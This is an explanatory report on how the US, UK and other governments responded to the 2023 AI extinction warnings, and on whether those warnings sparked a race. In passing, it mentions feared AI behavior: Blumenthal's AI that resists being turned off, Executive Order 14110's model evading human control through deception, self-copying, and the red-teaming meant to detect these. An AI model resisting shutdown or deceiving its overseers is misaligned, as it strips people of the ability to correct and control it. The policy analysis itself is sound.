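# Government reactions to the 2023 AI extinction warnings: did alerting states start a race?

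## What was the fear, and what were governments told in 2023?

In 2023, some of the best-known artificial intelligence researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies warned governments that the technology might escape human control and even cause human extinction. They did so in an open letter in March, a one-sentence statement in May, and US Senate hearings in May and July. Specialists had exchanged such warnings for years, but never so publicly or with so many well-known supporters. By the end of the year, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and both countries had announced institutes to test the most capable models.

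Some of the people most worried about AI had argued against alerting governments, because they thought officials who grasped what advanced AI could do might rush to build it. The events of 2023 offer some evidence on whether they were right.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring of 2023.

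People who worry that AI could cause extinction mainly worry about losing control of it. Developers train a modern AI system on huge quantities of data rather than writing out its behavior line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output improves, but developers cannot tell from those numbers what the system will aim at. Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, gave the simplest version of the worry in Time in 2023. She wrote that people may create artificial agents far smarter than themselves, with goals that conflict with humanity's and the ability to pursue them unaided. Humans would then be to those agents roughly what chimpanzees are to humans.

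### The race-ignition fear

People who accepted this argument still had to decide whom to tell. A government can regulate a technology, but it can also build it. The race-ignition fear is that telling governments about AGI will make them compete to build it first.

The feared sequence begins when a credible scientist tells an official that AI could kill everyone. The official infers that AI must be extraordinarily powerful, and useful to whoever controls it. Officials in rival governments have presumably heard the same warning and drawn the same conclusion. Waiting looks dangerous, so the government funds a crash program, an urgent state-directed effort to build a technology before rivals do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Rivals notice and follow. Each side then treats time spent on safety as time lost, so the scientist's warning hastens the disaster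 he wanted to prevent.

The fear comes true only if every step in the sequence happens. An official might not believe the scientist, or might believe him and turn to a regulator instead. But the sequence includes a crash program, so readers can check it against what governments later did.

Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), described the mechanism unusually plainly in *AGI Timelines in Governance* on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He sorted strategies by whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, and for the earlier case he advised against publicizing AGI risk to the general public. "It's difficult to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it's powerful", he wrote, so a campaigner might bring governments into the race sooner. He thought governments and defense establishments had a worrying record of not caring whether a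 powerful technology was dangerous.

Campos hedged this advice more than its later reputation might suggest. He gave it 60%, the lowest figure for any strategy on his list, and that was only his confidence that silence matters more if AGI comes early than late. If AGI came after 2030, he expected governments to discover its power on their own, so campaigners would reveal little by talking. He also limited the advice to a time when officials knew little about AGI. Once they were discussing it, he thought talking about accidents was probably a good strategy.

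Campos feared that governments would do a good deal of harm, and he also thought little would be lost by staying silent, which made the choice easy. He gave a 70% chance that, if AGI came before 2030, national policy would have no strong positive effect. He counted as strong only measures as severe as forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models during training. He guessed that shifting public opinion far enough would take more than seven years.

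Others held milder versions of this fear. In the spring of 2023, one contributor to an online forum recalled that before ChatGPT they had been mildly opposed to talking to governments about AGI, fearing that government interest would bring money and shorten the time available. The excitement over ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed completely reversed this writer's view. The writer now hoped to prepare officials in advance, with draft laws and treaties ready to sign, so that they could halt the largest training runs within weeks if an AI system did something frightening enough.

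The fear that warnings would start a race persisted after they became public. A critic of the campaign for a pause in AI development argued that warnings had already had this effect within the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the subject, had warned for years that powerful AI was dangerous. Most listeners concluded that nobody should build it, but a few concluded that they had better be the ones to build it, and the critic said this was how the rival AI companies came about. The critic warned that governments might split the same way, with far more power to do harm, and put the odds that pause advocacy did more good than harm at about even. A reader replied that the companies alone already had enough money and talent to end the world, and that governments entering the race might slow it by dividing the supply of researchers and chips.

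These are the views of a few individuals on specialist forums, and nobody seems to have counted how many people shared them or kept silent because of them. They do show that some people were weighing the fear shortly before the warnings, and that at least some of them thought ChatGPT had changed the trade-off.

### Grace's case for speaking up

Three days after Campos posted his list, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued against the assumption that two sides who understand AI must race. She modeled the choice as a game in which a side loses one unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance of doom, in which each side loses ten units. With no chance of doom, this is an ordinary arms race, and each side is always better off building. With certain doom, neither side has a reason to build. At a 50%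 chance, a side that builds alone loses one unit on average, because the equal chances of winning and losing ten cancel out, leaving only the unit lost by building. Each side then does best to copy the other, so they can both settle on not building.

On Grace's numbers, building AI is the better choice regardless of what the other side does only if the chance of doom is below 45%, and above 90% it is never the better choice. She said she had made the numbers up. The loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research, and a larger loss sharply lowers the 45% threshold. The game also shows a gap in the fear that warning governments would start a race. An official who learns only that AI is powerful stays in the arms race, but one who also becomes convinced of the danger may leave it. So a good deal depends on the mix of the two messages that officials receive.

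Grace also argued that societies slow down valuable technologies all the time, citing human cloning, nuclear energy and genetic engineering. She wrote that countries with very different cultures had often converged on similar caution without a treaty. She did not find people hard to persuade either. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and she had never had trouble discussing the risk with strangers, including many taxi drivers.

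Some readers thought she had underrated the obstacles. One objected that policymakers saw large gains from AI and only speculative risks, and that Washington and Beijing feared each other more than she had assumed in her payoffs. The same reader said that President Barack Obama had once asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and concluded that it described no immediate threat. If that reaction was typical, officials would probably dismiss a warning.

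### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories included Elon Musk and two leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which Fortune (2023) summarized as a way to give society more time to consider the risks. If the laboratories would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. This was a direct request for restraint, meaning government action that slows, limits or puts conditions on AI development because of its dangers.

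Most of the letter was about danger. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away their jobs and perhaps take control of civilization. They treated AI's power as a premise, writing that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. They complained of a race between companies and did not mention China.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested making it a single sentence. Hundreds of people signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

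The message was almost entirely about danger. The signers proposed no policy and named no country. An official could have inferred from the comparison with nuclear war that AI would bring power, since governments had once raced to build nuclear weapons, but the signers did not say so.

Critics immediately argued that AI companies gain when the public believes their products are far more advanced than they are. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on the ethics of AI, objected to hearing such warnings from people who had invested billions of dollars in those companies. Like Campos, the critics thought that talk of danger advertises power, but they expected it to attract customers and friendly regulators, while he had expected it to attract armies.

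### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Two weeks before the statement appeared, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held its first hearing on rules for AI. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry.

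Altman suggested that the government license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he agreed with the Republican Lindsey Graham that a new agency should issue the licenses and be able to revoke them. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organization, independent scientists with access to models before release, and eventually an international body. Montgomery disagreed with both about the agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself.

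The talk of danger mostly concerned elections, manipulation, copyright and jobs. Extinction came up when Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was the senator's own biggest nightmare, and Altman answered the question about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most, Altman replied, without saying how, that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong".

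The witnesses did even less to convey that AI was powerful. Altman called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", good at tasks but not at whole jobs. In his written testimony, excerpted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, he compared current models to a much larger and more complex version of the auto-complete on a phone. Marcus said that AGI was not that close and might be fifty years away. Most of what officials heard gave them little reason to want a Manhattan Project for AI.

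Rivalry with China came up occasionally. Altman said that American leadership was critical if powerful AI was to develop with democratic values in mind. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, mentioned work under way in China and among "our adversaries". Graham and Altman both treated China as a reason for wider rules. Graham told Altman that no world body would get the matter right unless it did something about China, and Altman answered that some controls had to apply globally. Altman had already cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent, and had argued that America's hold over the chip supply chain would let it set standards that others would have to join.

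The senators' comparisons also focused on harm and regulation. Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and he meant the bomb as a warning about consequences. Graham drew his comparison with the commission that licenses nuclear power plants. Senators repeatedly brought up social media, which they felt Congress had regulated too late. According to the law firm Pillsbury, several senators of both parties backed a federal AI agency that day, including Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

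The Senate heard a harder line on China from outside the group worried about extinction. On 13 June, Cain (2023), in *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism*, told another Judiciary subcommittee that China had used AI to build the world's most sophisticated surveillance state, with help from American business elites. His argument concerned human rights and did not depend on AGI.

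### The Senate hearing of 25 July

Opening the second hearing in July, eight weeks after the extinction statement, Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and described an AI that resists any attempt to turn it off. He had previously interpreted the threat as unemployment. His three witnesses, Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, all asked for binding rules, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

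Amodei gave senators the fullest message. He called extinction "at least potentially real" but too abstract to legislate about directly, and focused instead on biological weapons. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the hard-to-find knowledge that such weapons require. They found that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, but unreliably. Extrapolating two or three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them. Anthropic had already briefed a number of officials privately, and he reported that all of them found the results disquieting.

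He also explained more concretely than any other witness where AI's power comes from. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023), he told senators to multiply three things: the number of chips used in training, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of those chips, which doubled every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, which doubled about every year. His figures imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. If any testimony could have shown an ambitious official how to build more powerful AI, it was this one, and the method consisted mostly of buying chips.

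Amodei also warned about foreign rivals. He wrote that his company built a technology it considered so dangerous because "relinquishing this technology in the United States" would hand its power to adversaries with different values. His first recommendation was that the United States secure the AI supply chain "in order to maintain its lead" and keep the technology from bad actors. He described a chain running from chipmaking machines to chips to trained models on company servers, where thieves might copy them. He did not name China in the written text. Export controls are rules limiting the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models to other countries. Washington had already imposed them on chip sales to China in October 2022, so he was endorsing an existing policy. Anthropic kept to this line, and Semafor later reported that it backed stronger chip controls, a position at odds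 with that of Microsoft and Nvidia.

In the same document, Amodei wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release. He wrote that such standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He saw the tests and control of the supply chain as parts of one plan, in which control would give America "enough breathing room" to impose these standards on its own companies without losing its lead. The plan makes sense in that a country far ahead has time to be careful, but it also gives the country behind a reason to hurry. Campos had predicted in December that the 2022 controls would probably make China try harder than ever to build its own chip industry.

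Bengio took nearly the opposite approach to dealing with other countries. He said researchers who had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away now thought it could come within a few years or decades, and that they might lose control of it. He asked for licenses, independent audits and spending on safety at least equal to the world's spending on making AI more capable. He also wanted several highly secure laboratories to develop defenses against rogue AI. Of all the proposals at the hearing, this came closest to a big state program, but Bengio designed it to avoid a race. The laboratories would work under multilateral oversight, perhaps starting with the G7 countries, so that no single government held the results. He warned that even a democracy might stop being one if it had power over superhuman AI. He said China should be the first country to talk to about safety rules.

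Russell gave the fullest account of what AGI would be worth. He told senators that AGI was the field's stated goal, defined it as machines that match or exceed human abilities "in every relevant dimension", and put its cash value at no less than $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He then said that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and he compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens. He wanted an agency, licenses, a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and compulsory recall of systems that break the rules.

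Asked who America's competitors were, Russell named Britain as probably the closest in basic research. He had visited China a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from it. He said Chinese laboratories had mostly built inferior copies of American systems, although the government had declared its aim to lead the world and was probably spending more public money than Washington. While arguing for recalls of AI systems, he added that private investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI companies and that no government agency could match it, which would have discouraged an official considering a crash program.

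The senators emphasized different things. Blumenthal cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that the country knows "how to do big things". He wanted it to control AI through an agency that would also pay for research on countermeasures, and he dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." Hawley worried about a few corporations gaining the power of governments, and then about China. He asked Amodei whether the United States should restrict Chinese-made components, and what a successful invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said he knew little about the components, but he agreed that a very large fraction of chips passed through Taiwan and urged faster construction of American factories. Hawley concluded that the country needed to decouple its supply chain from China very quickly. His office's summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On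 Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed his questions about Big Tech, supply chains and offshored jobs.

Hawley pushed the supply-chain advice further toward confrontation than any other part of Amodei's testimony, while Russell's reassurance about China had little effect on the exchange. One hearing cannot show how officials in general understood the warnings, but in this one a senator responded to a mixed message by building on its competitive half.

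### Careless talk about China

Some safety advocates thought their own side had helped spread the idea of a race. In 2023 Oliver Sourbut, who soon afterwards joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, publicly criticised the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, for loose language about competition between the United States and China. Less than a month later he made a similar complaint about the blogger Scott Alexander, whose arms-race objection Grace had tried to answer in December 2022.

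Sourbut argued that lazy generalizations about rival blocs, with their talk of "us" and "them", reinforce themselves. He thought cooperation between the blocs was realistic but uncertain, and might be the only hope. If a machine destroyed everyone, he saw no benefit in belonging to the bloc that built it. His complaint bears on one part of the fear that warnings would start a race, which is that officials would assume their rivals were already racing. Advocates who described such a race as a fact encouraged that assumption in people already inclined to believe it. Campos, though cautious about publicity, had also advised against framing AI governance as "US vs China", because developers in China might come to regard safety as an annoyance that domineering Americans wanted to impose on them.

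## What did the United States do in 2023 and 2024?

The United States was already competing with China over AI before the 2023 warnings. By October 2022, five months before the pause letter, Biden's administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips and won $52 billion from Congress for the American chip industry. Over the next two years it added measures to make AI safer, while tightening the chip restrictions and urging the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The Commerce Department ran both the chip controls and the new AI safety institute, so its secretary, Gina Raimondo, oversaw a large part of each policy.

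### Chip policy before the warnings

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that regulates exports, issued two rules aimed at China. Companies needed a license to sell China the most powerful computing chips, or goods for its supercomputers and advanced chip factories. If a Chinese company owned the factory, officials would deny the license by default. Americans also needed a license to help advanced chip factories in China make chips. The rules were legally binding under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

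Officials gave mostly military reasons for the export controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they said China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Thea Rozman Kendler mentioned China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but none of the officials mentioned losing control of AI.

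Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). US officials used to think that staying a couple of generations ahead in important technologies was enough, but for advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), Commerce officials cited this aim when they briefed the public on the new rules.

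The $52 billion came from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed that August to rebuild American chip manufacturing and research. Sullivan boasted that it was more than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. American officials were therefore willing to spend heavily on a technology race even before the 2023 warnings. But the money subsidized private chip factories and research, and the Act did not direct anyone to build AGI. Sullivan said he wanted the subsidies to draw in private capital.

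### Promises from seven companies

The first measure of the new kind came on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four days later, Bengio, Russell and Amodei asked the Senate for binding rules.

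The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) set out eight promises by the companies. The most important was to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous abilities, which is known as red-teaming. They would check whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself. The test for self-copying came from the debate about losing control of AI. The companies also promised to publish reports on new models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft.

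These promises had no legal force. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covered the same issues, and the White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

The White House's agreement with the companies probably did little to slow them. They agreed to continue more carefully, four months after the signatories of the pause letter had asked laboratories to stop. They promised to test their models and publish the results, but not to hold back a model that did badly. Anthropic was already doing some of this testing, as Amodei's account of its work on biological weapons risks showed. The eighth promise even committed the companies to develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

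Meanwhile, the Pentagon was looking for ways to use the technology. In August 2023 it created Task Force Lima to assess generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and to coordinate its use across the armed forces.

### Tighter chip controls

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed gaps in its chip rules. The 2022 rules had restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so a manufacturer could slow the connections, keep most of the power and go on selling to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) described how officials dropped the connection test. The new rules restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density. They also required a license to sell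 controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, which stopped Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

Raimondo said the rules kept a "clear focus on military applications". According to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023), she told reporters that they protected technologies with clear implications for national security or human rights. But the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that officials also justified the changes partly by the danger that frontier AI could lead to better weapons of mass destruction. This resembled Amodei's warning to the Senate about biological weapons, except that the danger now came from a rival state with the technology.

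The export controls were the strongest measures of the period. They let officials deny a developer the means to train a large model, and no American developer faced anything comparable. They were meant to slow AI development in China, so whether they count as restraint depends on whose development is meant. Officials did cite dangers, but those were dangers from Chinese power.

### Executive Order 14110

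Thirteen days later, on 30 October, Biden signed the order that supporters of regulation had been waiting for. At the ceremony, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from AI's potential harms while ensuring that everyone could enjoy its benefits (*Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris*, 2023).

Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part applied to private companies. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and the legal definition gave three examples of such threats. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build biological,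 chemical or nuclear weapons, or it might find and exploit software flaws in powerful cyberattacks. The third example was loss of control, which Blumenthal had mistaken in May for unemployment. A model might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Companies had to report their current and planned training, their red-teaming results, how they protected the training and who held the model weights. Until the government issued its own testing standards, they had to include any red-teaming results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication. The July promises covered much the same subjects, but companies now had a legal duty to share any results they had.

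Officials cannot know what a model will be able to do before a company has trained it, so the order used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Biden set it provisionally at 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines, linked by fast networks in a single data center, could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The Commerce Secretary could change all these figures as the technology developed.

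Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, pointed out that much of the order nonetheless dealt with matters such as discrimination and job losses. Because the law concerns national defense, the duty let the government demand information about models that might threaten national security. The order did not create the agency Altman and Graham had wanted, which could have granted and revoked licenses.

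A company could therefore train a model of any size, as long as it reported what it was doing. It had to share its red-teaming results but did not have to act on them. The reporting rules gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release, so if they learned of an alarming result, they would have had to persuade the company or find some other legal power. The rules were still a mild form of restraint, because they placed a condition on AI development in response to its dangers.

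Biden also had foreign rivals in mind, and his order supports both fears of a race and hopes for cooperation. He told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train very large models that might help with cyberattacks. He wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead", and wanted the world's AI talent to come to America and stay so that the technology would be "made in America". But he also thought leadership meant building safeguards and promoting them to other countries, "including our competitors".

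A year later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had finished all of the first year's more than one hundred tasks on schedule. This is evidence that the government took the order seriously, but weaker evidence about whether companies changed their plans, since most of the tasks were for agencies. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

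### The AI Safety Institute

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The American institute began work in February 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that had developed measurements and technical standards for more than a century. The institute was meant to develop ways to test large language models, and in July 2024 NIST published its first draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks.

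The institute could not regulate anyone, and its access to models depended on companies' agreement. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Elizabeth Kelly, its director, said that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

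The agreements had no legal force, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency was withholding the texts because of "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). Outsiders therefore could not tell how long before release the institute would receive a model, or what would happen if the institute found something dangerous.

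Even so, the agreements let government scientists regularly examine the most capable models before the public could use them, which the scientists could not do when the warnings began. The next administration renegotiated the agreements, and they were still running in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The Senate's forums and roadmap

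Congress spent the same period learning about AI. In the summer of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, arranged three briefings for senators. One was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. That fall they held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 experts.

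The guests on the first day, 13 September, included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, as well as union and civil rights leaders. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, attended the forum on supporting American innovation, as did the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Another forum covered guarding against AI's risks, and another covered national security.

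The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. They listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had brought them together. They encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, and asked Senate committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. These proposals were much weaker than the licensing agency that several senators had supported a year earlier, and any testing requirement would still need another law.

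The senators were uncertain about AGI. They noted that experts disagreed about what it was, and asked the committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then design a policy. They also wanted intelligence agencies to keep monitoring adversaries' work on AGI. They asked when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons secrets. This resembles Campos's idea of AGI as a weapon to keep from others, but the senators raised it as a question for later study and did not propose that the government build such a system.

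Their most specific proposal was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and innovation outside defense, and they suggested emergency funding to reach that level quickly. Ambrose (2024), a science policy writer at the American Institute of Physics, compared this to the emergency money Schumer had helped secure for chips in the CHIPS Act. Rounds defended the sum by pointing to China's spending, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024).

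The senators' spending proposal was the closest the United States came to a crash program in these two years, but it fell well short of one. The money would have gone to many agencies for work on materials, robotics, biotechnology, chip design and the trustworthiness of AI, among other things, with no single goal and nobody in charge. The Hill reported that the proposed amount came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created years earlier to study competition in AI, so the figure did not originate with the warnings. The senators also asked for money for the AI Safety Institute but named no amount.

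Schumer told the Senate that Congress had set out to "enhance but also regulate" AI, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. Most outside commentators thought the roadmap did far more to enhance AI than to regulate it. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their reactions, along with praise from some in industry, including IBM's chief executive. A more patient commentator at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the roadmap as the start of a long legislative process.

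Congress ended its term in January 2025 without adopting either the general law on frontier AI sought by the officials most worried about safety or the spending plan sought by those most worried about competition. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), had already thought a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress. By October 2024, even a narrower bill on how federal agencies used AI looked unlikely to pass in the remaining five weeks, according to Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). That month Sullivan complained that federal money for research outside defense had "declined significantly" that year, while China's science budget was growing by 10%.

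### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), the separate policy on AI and national security that he had asked for in his executive order. It bound federal agencies, but private companies could choose whether to cooperate.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI contained the most detailed safety provisions the government had yet produced. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers on testing. It also told the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate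 the building of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological dangers. If the institute found a serious danger, it would tell the developer and recommend what to do, but it could not order the developer to act. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

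Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden warned that unless the government used AI with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He told officials to speed up visas for skilled workers, permits for data centers and power plants, and AI purchases by military and intelligence agencies. He also told intelligence agencies to focus more on foreign threats to American AI companies. The Jakarta Post's report, *US unveils national security plan to step up use of AI* (2024), led with the order to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to use AI more.

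But Biden left companies to build frontier AI. He told defense, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when they planned new computing facilities, which is far less than paying for a state laboratory. Sullivan explained the thinking that day in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), a speech to military and intelligence officers. He said the private sector had driven most recent progress in AI, and it was "a good thing that taxpayers don't have to foot the full bill" for training. The United States already had a lead without a Manhattan Project for AI, so it had less reason to start one.

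Sullivan also told the officers that he was uncertain how AI would develop. Some experts had told him that it would improve exponentially and might transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had stalled or soon would. He said his job was to prepare for the whole range of outcomes. He seems to have taken the possibility of very powerful AI seriously without being convinced it was coming, which may be one reason he asked for faster adoption of existing systems rather than a project to build AGI.

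### Why officials wanted both

Biden's officials regarded safety and competition as compatible aims. They said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) that Biden had ordered the memorandum to keep America's edge over its rivals while building effective safeguards. Sullivan summed up the policy as "Protect and promote", meaning that the United States should guard its most advanced technology while helping AI spread abroad.

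He also argued that the two aims went together. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he told the officers, and people are slow to use a system they do not trust. Testing and clear rules would give them confidence, so safety would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down". He compared AI to the early railroads, where safety standards had let trains run faster. Kelly had made a similar point about the institute's agreements. The argument suited an administration that had to persuade generals and companies as well as critics of the industry.

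The argument is strongest for ordinary failures, such as a system that gives unreliable advice or leaks secrets. An officer who knows that testers have checked a tool for these faults has good reason to use it sooner. The argument is weaker for the danger the signers of the extinction statement had in mind. If tests showed that a new model might escape human control, the safe course would be to delay it or give it up, and a rival who ignored the danger would get ahead for a time. Amodei had accepted in his Senate testimony that such delays might be necessary.

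Sullivan held to his view until the end of the administration. At one of its last press briefings, covered in the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, he called the speed of AI the greatest challenge to national security and said that America had "to stay ahead" and "to shape the rules". After leaving office, he said on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach was to "compete like hell" with China while managing the competition closely enough to prevent a conflict. He thought this could work even if AI became very powerful, as long as the two governments kept talking.

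## What did Britain, Europe, China and international bodies do?

While American officials were tightening chip controls and asking companies for safety reports, the European Union and China imposed legal duties on AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Britain, the G7 group of wealthy democracies and the United Nations relied on declarations and voluntary codes, although Britain also set up a government team to test the most capable models.

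### Britain changes direction

On 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, the UK government set out its plans in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). In it, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that she wanted Britain to become an "AI superpower" and did not intend to introduce new laws at first. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. The principles had no legal force, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator.

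Officials had already given existential risk from AGI as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a central team to monitor. They added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

Four weeks later, ministers gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce to work on general-purpose models. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mostly described the taskforce in terms of competition. The taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities, make Britain globally competitive in a "strategic technology", and spend its money on infrastructure and AI for public services. The document presented safety chiefly as a way to win the public's trust. The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and ministers modeled it on the one that had bought Britain's COVID vaccines.

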